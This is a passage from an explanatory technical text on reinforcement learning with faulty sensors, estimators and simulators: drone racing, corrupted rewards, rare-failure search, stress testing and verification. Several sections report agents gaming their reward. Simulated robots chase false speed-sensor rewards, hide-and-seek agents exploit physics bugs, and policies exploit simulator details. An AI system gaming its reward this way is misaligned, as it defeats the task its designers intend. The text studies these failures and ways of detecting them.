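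They fitted nine Gaussian processes to this error, one for each component of position, velocity and orientation. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can generate many random curves resembling the recorded ones. Each curve changes smoothly over time, as drift does. Such errors are harder to handle than independent noise at every step, which largely averages out. The team added the generated errors to the simulator, along with a correction for the difference between simulated and measured accelerations, and trained the policy further.

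Swift was compared in simulation with three other controllers: a policy trained on exact positions and simple aerodynamics, a policy trained with randomly varied observations and dynamics, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four finished the track under ideal conditions. With realistic estimation errors or realistic aerodynamics, none of the other three completed a lap, while Swift finished with slightly longer lap times.

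The test errors came from the same model that Swift had trained on, which gave it an advantage. When the team also gave that error model to the alternatives, they completed more of the track, but only Swift finished reliably. The result suggests that the kind of error used in training matters, since one of the alternatives had already trained with generic random variation. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the viewing reward, because the simulated errors were the same whether or not a controller kept the gates in view.

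### Ten lost races

On the real track, Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate and two because it was slower.

The policy received no information about the other drone, so better estimates of Swift's own position would not have revealed the opponent's position. The gate collisions could have come from a wrong estimate, an error in the simulated aerodynamics, or a policy that left too little room.

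The reward also did not fully match the aim of winning, because it encouraged fast progress regardless of the opponent's position. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift may have taken too much risk when it was ahead and too little when it was behind. Human pilots could slow down when they had a clear lead.

### Racing with one camera

Swift's team needed motion capture to measure the estimation errors. In April 2025, the organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi banned motion capture, even for tuning, and allowed only one camera and an inertial sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, from Delft University of Technology. It flew two laps in 16.56 seconds, reached 28 metres per second and beat three human world champions in knockout heats. The organisers recorded no finishing time for the human pilot in any of those heats, or for either drone in the final.

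The estimator failed during fast flight. The policy could command up to 7 g of thrust, and with added vibration and sensor noise, the accelerometer exceeded its 16 g limit. Its readings became wildly wrong, so the Kalman filter lost track of the drone and the drone crashed.

The team changed the filter but not the policy. The new filter compares the measured acceleration with a value calculated from a model of the drone. If the two differ by more than 22 metres per second squared, it uses the calculated value and raises its own variance, which gives gate sightings more weight. The controller that won the time trial completed two of four flights with the old filter and all three with the new one. Seven flights is a small sample, but the recorded data also point to the accelerometer as the cause of both crashes.

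The simulator poorly predicted such failures. Six controllers each completed about 90 percent of their simulated flights, and their simulated lap times closely matched the real ones. Simulated crash rates matched real ones less well because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the vision-based estimate.

Other teams also rely on fewer sensors and tracking systems. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that raced competitively against a champion, with no motion capture in the arena or during tuning. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reports on a US race in which every team flies the same drone, with one camera and no GPS or lidar.

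The Delft drone, like Swift, needed a reward term for its camera, a penalty when the next gate was more than 60 degrees off the camera's axis. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this partly to the separation between vision and control, which means their policy trains as if the state estimate were perfect. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, removed the separation by training a policy to fly a racetrack from camera pixels alone. It learned to point the camera towards the gates without a reward for doing so, presumably because looking away now deprived it of information during training. *SkyDreamer* (2025) also trains a racing policy directly from camera images, but its learned model can output an estimate of the drone's state, including its position, which engineers can still test. Some fusion controllers also read raw magnetic measurements instead of an estimated state.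 Bahnam and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that racing from images alone had not yet matched the best systems with an estimator.

### Sensor errors that change the reward

Both racing drones trained in simulators that calculated the reward from the exact position, so an estimation error could not make a bad flight score well. A robot that learns on its own hardware lacks this protection, and so did the heater trained on a faulty thermometer. The thermometer's error was constant, but an error that occurs only in certain situations can be worse, because training can steer the robot into those situations.

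Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse this problem with a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state s into the one the robot observes:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

In one of their examples, water in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor. The sensor is accurate everywhere else, but in the shower it reads 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is. Ordinary training would therefore teach the robot to stand in the shower.

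"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no learning method can solve the problem of faulty reward readings without some assumption about the errors. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking a cake. The readings could be correct, or the true rewards could be 0 and 0.4, with a sensor that reports 1 minus the truth. The robot gets the same data in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If its true rewards over t steps add up to G in the first case, they add up to t − G in the second, so it can't do well in both. Any policy's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable total is at least half that of the worst policy.

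Limiting the number of faulty states does not help an ordinary reinforcement learning robot, which still goes to the state with the highest reading, but cross-checking does help. If at most q states give false readings, and the robot can observe the shower's reward from more than 2q states, a majority of the readings must be right. If one state may be faulty, the robot needs readings from three. An ordinary reinforcement learning robot can measure the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, but a robot could also learn about it elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. Engineers can apply the same majority rule to duplicate sensors, as long as the sensors don't fail together. Three accelerometers of the same type, for example, could all exceed their limits in the same sharp turn.

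When no cross-check is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among states with a high observed reward, instead of taking the highest. They tested this in a small grid with four good squares worth 0.9 each and one faulty square that read 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Random choice among squares reading at least 0.8 gave almost the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. With only one good square, the same rule gave a true reward of 0.05, so the method depends on good options outnumbering faulty ones.

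Everitt and colleagues assume that the robot always knows which state it is in. They leave open what happens if the state information is wrong as well as the reward. This is likely on a real robot, where the policy and the reward may both depend on the same speed estimate.

### Faulty contact and speed sensors in simulation

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added sensor faults to two standard simulated robots that earn reward for running forwards. In the Ant, a four-legged robot, the fault represents an accelerometer that saturates under hard footfalls, which makes the speed reading too high. In the two-legged HalfCheetah, it represents a downward-facing camera that overestimates speed when it gets too close to the ground.

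| Robot | When the fault occurs | False reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Contact force above 400 and speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | Front tip below −0.23 metres and speed above 6 | 1 point per millimetre below zero |

The smallest false rewards are 4,000 and 230 points, while running at the threshold speeds earns only 3.5 and 6 points if each unit of speed earns one point. With TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, the robots pursued the false reward at the expense of running. This strategy was also unstable in the Ant, where the policy scored lower than one trained on the correct reward. The researchers suspect that seeking hard impacts does not lead to a steady gait.

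Their method checks new experience before the policy can learn from it:

1. The robot first moves at random, which rarely triggers the fault. These data train a reward model and a critic.
2. When a later step earns a reward that differs from the reward model's prediction by more than a set threshold, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains one with the new step and one without it.
3. It runs both resulting policies in the simulator and scores them with the current reward model and critic.
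4. If the policy trained with the new step scores lower, the program discards the step and resets the robot.

A single hard landing with a huge reward would train the first copy to land hard more often. The reward model was trained on normal movement, so it gives that copy a low score, and the program discards the landing. If the scores are always within ε of the true return, the method rejects every step that would lower the true return by more than 2ε.

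Over ten training runs per robot, the method performed about as well as training on the correct reward. It took 3 times as long as ordinary training for the Ant and 4.2 times as long for the HalfCheetah.

A simpler method worked almost as well. The researchers trained the reward model on the random movements, froze it, and then trained the policy on its scores instead of the sensor's. On average, this matched training on the correct reward for both robots, but slightly more runs failed than with the full method. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model and its true performance collapsed. The tests with the two sensor faults therefore provide only weak evidence that the extra check is needed.

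Both approaches need fault-free starting data, and the full method also used the exact simulator to score the policies. The simulated faults add points to the reward but leave the robot's other readings intact, an assumption that may not hold on real hardware. A speed sensor that reads 5 when the true speed is 3 could feed the same wrong number to both the reward and the reward model. The model's prediction would then match the observed reward, and the check would never start. Another of the researchers' tests, set in a small grid world, has this difficulty. Stepping on a bucket makes every tomato plant appear watered, and the method worked only when they supplied a model of the world that tracked the real plants.

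### Testing an estimator on its own

The most direct test compares the estimate with motion capture, as Swift's team did. Without motion capture, objects of known size can serve as a reference. Bahnam and colleagues used the estimated position to calculate where each gate should appear in the image, then measured its overlap with the gate the camera recorded. They used the overlap to correct for changes in the camera's angle, which shifted on its flexible mount after crashes. An error of 2 degrees moves the apparent position of a gate 10 metres away by 35 centimetres. In simulated flights that started with errors of up to 2 degrees, the correction reduced the average error to between 0.1 and 0.7 degrees, depending on the axis.

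A Kalman filter also outputs a variance, which engineers can check separately by dividing the squared difference between measurement and prediction by P + R. For the near gate in the earlier example, this is 0.2² / (0.03 + 0.01) = 1. Over many updates the average should be close to 1. An average of 5 would mean the real errors are much larger than the filter's variances imply. With motion capture, engineers can instead divide the squared true error by the filter's variance alone.

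A variance that is too small can make a filter reject correct measurements. The Delft filter accepts a gate sighting only if

(distance from the predicted position)² < 16 · N² · (total position variance)

where N is the number of corners it has detected. With four corners and a variance of 0.0025 square metres, the limit is 0.8 metres. If the filter understated its variance by a factor of 16, the limit would shrink to 0.2 metres, and the filter could start discarding the sightings it needed to recover.

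Replaying recorded sensor data lets engineers compare two estimators on the same flight. When Bahnam and colleagues ran the data from a crashed flight through their corrected filter, the new estimate showed the drone heading into the gate. Only the three later flights tested whether the drone would avoid hitting the gate when it flew with the corrected filter. The replay couldn't test this, because a different estimate would have led to different commands, and so to a different flight with different sensor readings.

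Engineers can also deliberately add noise and delays, or drop data. At 28 metres per second, a drone moves 48 centimetres in 17 milliseconds. In a simulation that delayed images by that amount, the Delft filter had a typical error of 10 centimetres when it matched each image to the moment the camera took it, and 29 centimetres when it treated the image as current.

Interference from a bad camera cable corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images on ten flights. The drone could complete the track with half of its images corrupted. With 75 percent corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed one gate and hit the next.

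### The same estimator under a new policy

An estimator that passes these tests with one policy may fail with another, because its average error depends on how the policy moves the machine. Suppose the error is 5 centimetres in gentle flight and 50 centimetres in sharp turns. A policy that spends 2 percent of its time in sharp turns has an average error of 5.9 centimetres. If more training makes the policy faster, so that it spends 20 percent of its time in sharp turns, the average rises to 14 centimetres even though the estimator has not changed. The Delft drone's two faults followed this pattern, since hard acceleration saturated the accelerometer and bent the camera cable.

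Swift's team checked for this effect. They had built their first error model from flights in which the policy used motion capture, but the retrained policy used the onboard estimate. They measured the errors again with the retrained policy and trained a third policy on the new measurements. In simulation, the second and third policies differed by 0.02 seconds in lap time and 9 centimetres in distance from the gate centres. One round of measurement was therefore enough on that track, where successive policies flew similarly.

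Old data is even less reliable when the reward depends on the faulty sensor, because training then pushes the robot toward movements that trigger the fault. Random movement hardly ever triggers the faults in Opryshko and colleagues' robots, so an engineer who tested the speed sensor on such movement would find it accurate. TD3 would still learn the gait that makes the sensor fail.

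## Searching for rare failures in trained driving and walking policies

The heater policy that never trained below −7 degrees had a correct reward and an accurate sensor but left the room cold at −10. Training mostly improves a policy in situations that come up often, so a policy can score well on average and act badly in a rare situation. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for such failures in two simulated tasks.

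In the driving task, a policy steers a car around a randomly generated track, earning reward for progress and losing a large amount if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, a policy has to keep a humanoid body standing from a different starting pose in each run. The run fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres, and the policy then loses a large amount of reward. Both policies get their readings directly from the simulator, so a poor state estimate can't explain their failures. Across five trained policies per task, the typical car hit a wall once in 1,000 runs and the typical humanoid fell once in 110,000.

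### What 10,000 clean runs exclude

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

After 10,000 clean runs, engineers can therefore exclude only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. The typical humanoid would pass such a test 91 percent of the time. Engineers would need about 330,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall at least once, which is more than the roughly 275,000 runs used to train it. Real driving is even harder to test this way. Knox and colleagues used an estimate that a sober teenager drives roughly 75,000 km per crash, so showing that a car is at least that safe would take 225,000 km without a crash. Engineers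 would have to repeat the whole test if they then changed the policy.

The bound also requires independent runs, and simulator tests can easily violate this condition. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tested a simulated humanoid by resetting many copies together and pushing them all after the same delay, when every copy was at the same point in its stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88 percent of them, but a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50 percent. These percentages reflected that one point in the stride, so adding more copies would not have corrected them. When Bora pushed each copy at its own random moment within one second, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3 to 47 percent. If the shared moment had fallen in a stable part of the stride, the original test could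 have produced thousands of runs without a fall, which would have been little evidence that the robot could withstand pushes at other moments.

### Learning from weaker policies

Random testing spends most of its runs on easy situations. Picking harder ones requires some idea of where the policy fails, but the final policy fails too rarely to supply examples. Uesato and colleagues took the examples from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker:

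1. Keep the starting condition and outcome of each training run, leaving out the earliest runs, in which the policy failed very often.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions.
3. Draw 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and find the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
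4. Run the final policy on it. If the policy succeeds, draw a new set.

Only the last step needs a simulated run, which takes far longer than a prediction. The table shows the expected number of runs to find one failure, as the median over five policies with the range in brackets.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

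For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The search can work even when the predicted probabilities are far too high, as long as they rank the starting conditions in roughly the right order. If the predictor gives two tracks failure probabilities of 20 and 2 percent when the final policy's true rates are 0.2 and 0.02 percent, the search still picks the more dangerous track. However, the method depends on the weaker policies failing in the same kinds of places as the final one. A car that learned late in training to corner faster might crash on tracks where earlier policies were safe, and the predictor would have no examples of such crashes.

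Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting poses that had led to falls in training. This method took a median of 10,000 runs to find a fall, but it found no falls for one of the five policies. That policy had learned to handle those poses but could still fall from others.

Rare failures also make it hard to choose between policies. Random testing of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at different stages of training, found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those 36. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the most reliable. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a version that was over three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

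### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search that finds a crash in five runs doesn't mean that the car crashes in one run out of five. Importance sampling corrects for the deliberate choice of hard cases by giving each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is how often its starting condition occurs normally, and q(xᵢ) is how often it occurs in the test.

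Suppose 1 percent of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on 10 percent of those and nowhere else. Its true crash rate is 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 random runs would produce about one crash. If engineers instead put hairpins on half of the 1,000 test tracks, they see about 50 crashes. They weight each crash by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 1 in 1,000 but based on far more crashes.

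The test still has to include some ordinary tracks, because otherwise it could never detect an unexpected crash on one. Each ordinary track has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single such crash would triple the estimate.

Uesato and colleagues chose starting conditions in proportion to the square root of the predicted failure probability, so a track with four times the predicted risk was chosen only twice as often. They prove that this minimises random error in the estimated failure rate when the predictions are right. Wrong predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being chosen. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, the method needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000, though 15,000 is still a lot for a real robot.

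### Stress-testing a collision-avoidance system

In some systems, the danger builds up over many steps rather than depending on the starting conditions. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) studied prototypes of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when aircraft come too close. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

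Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second program, the adversary, controls the random events in the simulator, which in this case are the pilots' own manoeuvres. It receives the following reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose;
- at the end, a fixed bonus R if there was a near-collision;
- otherwise, minus the aircraft's closest distance.

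The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the adversary searches for the most likely sequence that leads to a near-collision. For example, ten events that each have a probability of 0.5 lower the adversary's score by 6.9 points, while a single event with a probability of 0.0001 lowers it by 9.2, so the adversary would choose ten ordinary manoeuvres over one extreme one.

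This reward can itself be misspecified. If the bonus R is 0, a near-collision that loses 40 points for unlikely events scores −40. A likelier encounter that loses 10 points for unlikely events and 20 for missing by 20 units of distance scores −30, so the adversary would choose the miss. The bonus has to be large enough that any near-collision scores higher than a miss.

The aviation authority supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with no access to its internal state. The adversary therefore picked seeds for the simulator's random number generator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) attributes this design to the complexity of the sensor, aircraft and pilot models. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter.

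In 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found 18 near-collisions. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because the starting positions already made a conflict likely and the adversary then increased the danger. In nearly six million random encounters with a later version of ACAS X, the near-collision rate was about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for the older system, TCAS.

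With three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions in 100 encounters. In some, all three aircraft received instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one gets conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

The team also ran two simulators in parallel to look for encounters that one system handled and the other did not. Of the 27,000 paths recorded in each direction, 28 ended in a near-collision only under ACAS X and 39 only under TCAS. A newer system can be safer overall and still be worse in particular situations. In several of these cases, ACAS X had waited longer before alerting the pilots, a delay that also reduces unnecessary alerts.

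### Could the failures really happen?

Some of the encounters look contrived, such as a group in which two aircraft are about to pass each other in level flight at different heights when one suddenly accelerates vertically towards the other. An adversary with enough freedom can make almost any system fail, and engineers who fix every such case may make the system worse. For example, making ACAS X intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres would cause more alerts on ordinary flights.

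The main answer to this objection is to weight failures by their likelihood. Adaptive stress testing ranks the failures it finds by probability, and importance sampling counts each failure only as much as it would contribute in normal use. Uesato and colleagues also restricted their search to tracks and poses that could come up in ordinary testing, so the failures they found may be rare but still fall within the task.

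The weights are only as accurate as the model used to calculate them. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful. A model could just as easily underestimate a danger. The most likely failure may also account for little of the total risk. For example, one route to failure with a probability of 1 in a million contributes less risk than 10,000 different routes at 1 in 100 million each, which total 1 in 10,000.

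*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars and language models. It adds that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure rates provide guarantees. A map of results over chosen scenarios, such as the 1,024 used for one plasma controller, doesn't provide guarantees either.

### Walking policies that exploit the simulator

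A search in simulation can find only the failures that the simulator can produce, and a policy may succeed there by relying on the simulator's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers could ride on top of boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The reward matched the intended task, but these strategies would not work in a real room.

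This matters for legged robots because nearly all modern research on robot walking trains policies in simulation first, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot, some with a memory of earlier steps and some without. The policies with memory earned much more reward in a simulator with fixed physics, but on the real robot they did no better than the others, and neither kind walked consistently. The researchers concluded that the policies with memory had learned to exploit details of the simulated physics. They inferred this from the lost advantage and did not identify which details were exploited.

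They then gave the simulated robot a different body in each run by randomising 61 parameters. Joint damping varied from 50 to 150 percent of its normal value and joint mass from 70 to 130 percent, while the pelvis's centre of mass moved by several centimetres or more. A gait that works only for one exact body therefore earns little reward. The table shows how long the policies stayed upright and walking in simulation, averaged over ten random bodies. Each test ended at 40 seconds.

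| Policy | Trained on one body | Trained on random bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 14.8 s | 22.1 s |
| With memory | 23.5 s | 40.0 s |

The test bodies came from the same ranges as the training bodies, which favours the right-hand column. The hardware results are more convincing. Every policy with memory that had trained on random bodies walked for at least 40 seconds on the real Cassie. Those without memory shook so much that the team did not risk a full test. A network with memory can use its recent movements to estimate what kind of body it has and adjust its responses, which a network without memory cannot do.

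Randomisation isn't always necessary. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that a four-legged robot trotted and paced successfully after training without it, although pacing was less robust on the real robot than in simulation. Randomising a model's parameters also can't add physics that the model leaves out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) addresses this by using a neural network to disturb the simulated joints during training. The resulting policies kept walking in a simulated test with soft, uneven ground and altered feet.

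In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that making a simulator more accurate did not reliably produce policies that worked. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Singh trained 18 copies of it further on new data, and all of them predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of the 18 produced policies that failed when Singh tested them in a separate physics simulator. The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground and includes no hardware tests.

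### What a proof covers

Formal verification can rule out failures that a search might miss. It proves that a controller keeps a system within stated limits for every starting state and every disturbance in a stated range. The proof needs a mathematical model of the system and holds only for that model.

The heater is simple enough to verify by hand. In hourly steps, the room follows

T_next = T + (O − T)/10 + P

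Suppose the policy sets the power to P = 2 + (20 − T). Substituting this gives

T_next = 22 + O/10 − T/10

If the room is between 18 and 22 degrees and the outdoor air is between −10 and 10, the room's temperature an hour later is at least 22 − 1 − 2.2 = 18.8 and at most 22 + 1 − 1.8 = 21.2. The room therefore stays between 18 and 22, and the same argument applies to every later hour. The power also stays within the heater's limits of 0 and 4 kilowatts. This argument covers the infinitely many combinations of temperatures in these ranges without any test runs.

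If someone opens a window and R drops from 10 to 5, a room at 22 degrees falls to 15.6 within the hour when it is −10 outside. The proof was correct, but it covered only a room with the window closed. A proof can also establish the wrong property, just as a reward can measure the wrong thing.

Neural networks are harder to verify because they combine many such formulas. In a common type, each unit is either off or on, and each combination gives a different linear rule. Twenty units allow about a million combinations, and 300 allow about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs calculate bounds that cover many combinations at once, so they can avoid checking most of them individually. In 2017, researchers at Stanford verified properties of 300-unit networks that give collision-avoidance advice to drones. Their proofs covered the advice but not the paths the aircraft would then follow.

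Proving that a network and its plant are safe together is harder, because small uncertainties grow from step to step. As of 2025, most shared test problems for this task had controllers with at most a few hundred units and plants with no more than about a dozen state variables. Bora's humanoid policy is not much larger, with 384 units in its hidden layers, but it takes more than 250 inputs, and the equations of motion change whenever a foot touches the ground. Lee and colleagues noted in 2018 that verification of large systems often relies on simplified models or covers only part of the system, and that a failed proof attempt may not show whether the system is safe.

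### Similar rules, different actions

Engineers can also try to summarise a policy as a list of readable rules. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tested how much such a list reveals about policies for simple simulated tasks, such as CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. Liu divided auditability into six properties and tested each separately.

| Property | Test | Result on CartPole |
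|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Replay the recorded actions and check for later edits | Passed |
| Lossless coding | Compress the record and restore it exactly | Passed |
| Rule coverage | Share of steps with a matching rule | 98.3% |
| Behavioural agreement | Share of new states where two policies act alike | 51.4% |
| Composition quality | Score of a policy built from the combined rules | 206 of 500 |
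| Reliability of value estimates | Score of a policy that chooses actions by learned values | 9 of 500 |

The rules come from a grid that divides the possible states into 256 cells. If a policy pushed left at least eight times in a cell, and on at least 70 percent of its visits there, "push left" becomes the rule for that cell. Two separately trained policies both had rules for 77 of the cells, and the rules matched in every one. But on 10,000 new states, the two policies chose the same action only 51.4 percent of the time. Always guessing each policy's most common action would have been right 51.3 percent of the time.

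The 70 percent threshold is part of the reason this is possible. If two policies each push left in 70 percent of a cell's states, and the states where they push right don't overlap, they agree in only 40 percent of the states.

High coverage was also a poor guide to performance. The policy built from the combined rules had a rule for nearly every step but scored 206, while four of the eight original policies reached the maximum of 500. CartPole is a toy problem, and Liu's only other task was a simulated swinging arm, so the gaps may not be the same size on larger machines. Rules extracted from a greenhouse's actuators would still need to be compared separately with what the controller does in new conditions.

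## Value estimates in the cooling of commercial buildings

In Liu's CartPole audit, a policy that chose its actions by learned values scored 9 out of a possible 500, but the same approach has saved energy on real machinery. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran at two sites. In most of the earlier cases, a policy network turns readings into commands, and the critic is not used after training. The cooling controller, which has no policy network, predicts the results of many possible commands and sends the one with the best prediction, so an error in the value estimate can directly affect how the equipment runs.

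Each plant circulates chilled water through the buildings to pick up heat. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move that heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. A command consists of 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of towers in use.

### From plant records to a command

The reward for each five-minute step is the negative of the plant's energy use. Comfort and safe operation are treated as limits, because the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values for breaking them. This avoids the need for a weight like the one that left the heater's room at 17 degrees, but someone still has to write the limits correctly.

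Ten neural networks learn from records of the plant's operation. Each takes 50 sensor readings and a proposed command and makes 25 predictions: the average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited quantities will reach in that time. The team retrained the networks every day. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It generates up to 100,000 commands that obey the fixed rules for settings.
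2. It runs each command through the ten networks.
3. It discards commands that could push a limited quantity past its limit.
4. It sends the command with the lowest predicted power, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

In 5 percent of steps, it instead collects new data by trying a promising command that the networks disagree about. If no command remains after the third step, the plant's existing controller takes over.

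The predictions exclude anything that happens after 15 minutes, so the controller can't learn to cool a building ahead of a hot afternoon. Chillers also couldn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, so choosing how many to run required a longer forecast. The team left that choice to hand-written rules.

### Alternate days at two sites

One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and the existing one alternated daily for three months at each site. The existing controller followed fixed rules that engineers had tuned before the trial. The team dropped the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, so that a run of mild days could not favour either controller.

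The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It saved most in cool weather and at low loads, probably because a plant near full capacity leaves the controller few options. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which used more power in the towers but gave the chillers cooler water and so lowered total energy use. At one site the savings grew during the trial, and the team could not tell whether the cause was more data, software fixes or autumn weather.

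Both controllers stayed within the limits most of the time, at similar rates. Some limits were too tight, and both controllers broke them. Others conflicted and left the learned controller with no permitted command. The team found more mistakes in the limits when the old controller did something sensible that the learned one was not allowed to do. The team judged comfort in the trial by these limits, so it would have missed any discomfort that no limit covered.

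A value estimate can make accurate predictions and still mislead if a sensor is faulty. A chiller's own thermometer sometimes read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared reading to exactly 45°F. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the shared thermometer was correct. If that thermometer read 2°F low, the water was too warm, but the value estimate would still have predicted the false reading accurately.

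### Why the best-looking setting disappoints

Suppose ten settings all use 200 kilowatts, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 kilowatts. The controller picks the setting with the lowest prediction, which is usually a large underestimate. That prediction averages 192.3 kilowatts, which falsely implies a saving of almost 4 percent.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied how the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overrated in business decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures. When the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner is overrated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. More generally, if the estimate for each option is right on average,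 the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. This is because the winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best, which averages out to the best true value, and the winner's true value can't be higher than that.

If 100,000 commands had independent errors, the chosen command's value would be overestimated by about 4.4 standard deviations. The cooling controller's overestimate should be much smaller, because nearly identical commands have nearly identical errors, and shared errors don't affect which command is chosen. Real differences between the options also reduce the overestimate. With three options, it averages 0.85 standard deviations when their true values are equal, but 0.22 when those values are one standard deviation apart.

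Errors don't have to be random to have this effect. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that if m actions are equally good, and the errors average zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C / (m − 1))

For ten actions and C = 1, the bound is 1/3. It is exact when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low.

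Overrating the settings can make a poor one rank first only if the errors differ between settings. If every estimate of power use were 8 kilowatts too low, the ranking would stay the same. The savings of 9 and 13 percent come from measured energy use, so the optimizer's curse did not inflate them.

### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Many critics learn by bootstrapping, which means that they use their own prediction for the next step as part of the training target:

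target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Taking the maximum favors the most overrated action in the next state, and the target carries that error back to the current state. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. If the estimates in the next state are already b units too high on average, the target is too high by γ(b + 1.54) on average. Starting from b = 0 with γ = 0.99, the error is 1.5 units one step back, 3.0 two steps back and 14.6 ten steps back, and it levels off at about 152. In practice the error grows more slowly because training averages out some of the noise and the actions are not all equally good.

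Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the effect in Atari games by comparing predicted values with the returns that the finished policies earned. The predictions of DQN, a standard algorithm, were consistently too high. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores dropped when the overestimation began. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found the same bias in simulated robots, where a separate actor chose the actions. Training moves the actor towards actions that the critic overrates, and those actions then enter the critic's next targets.

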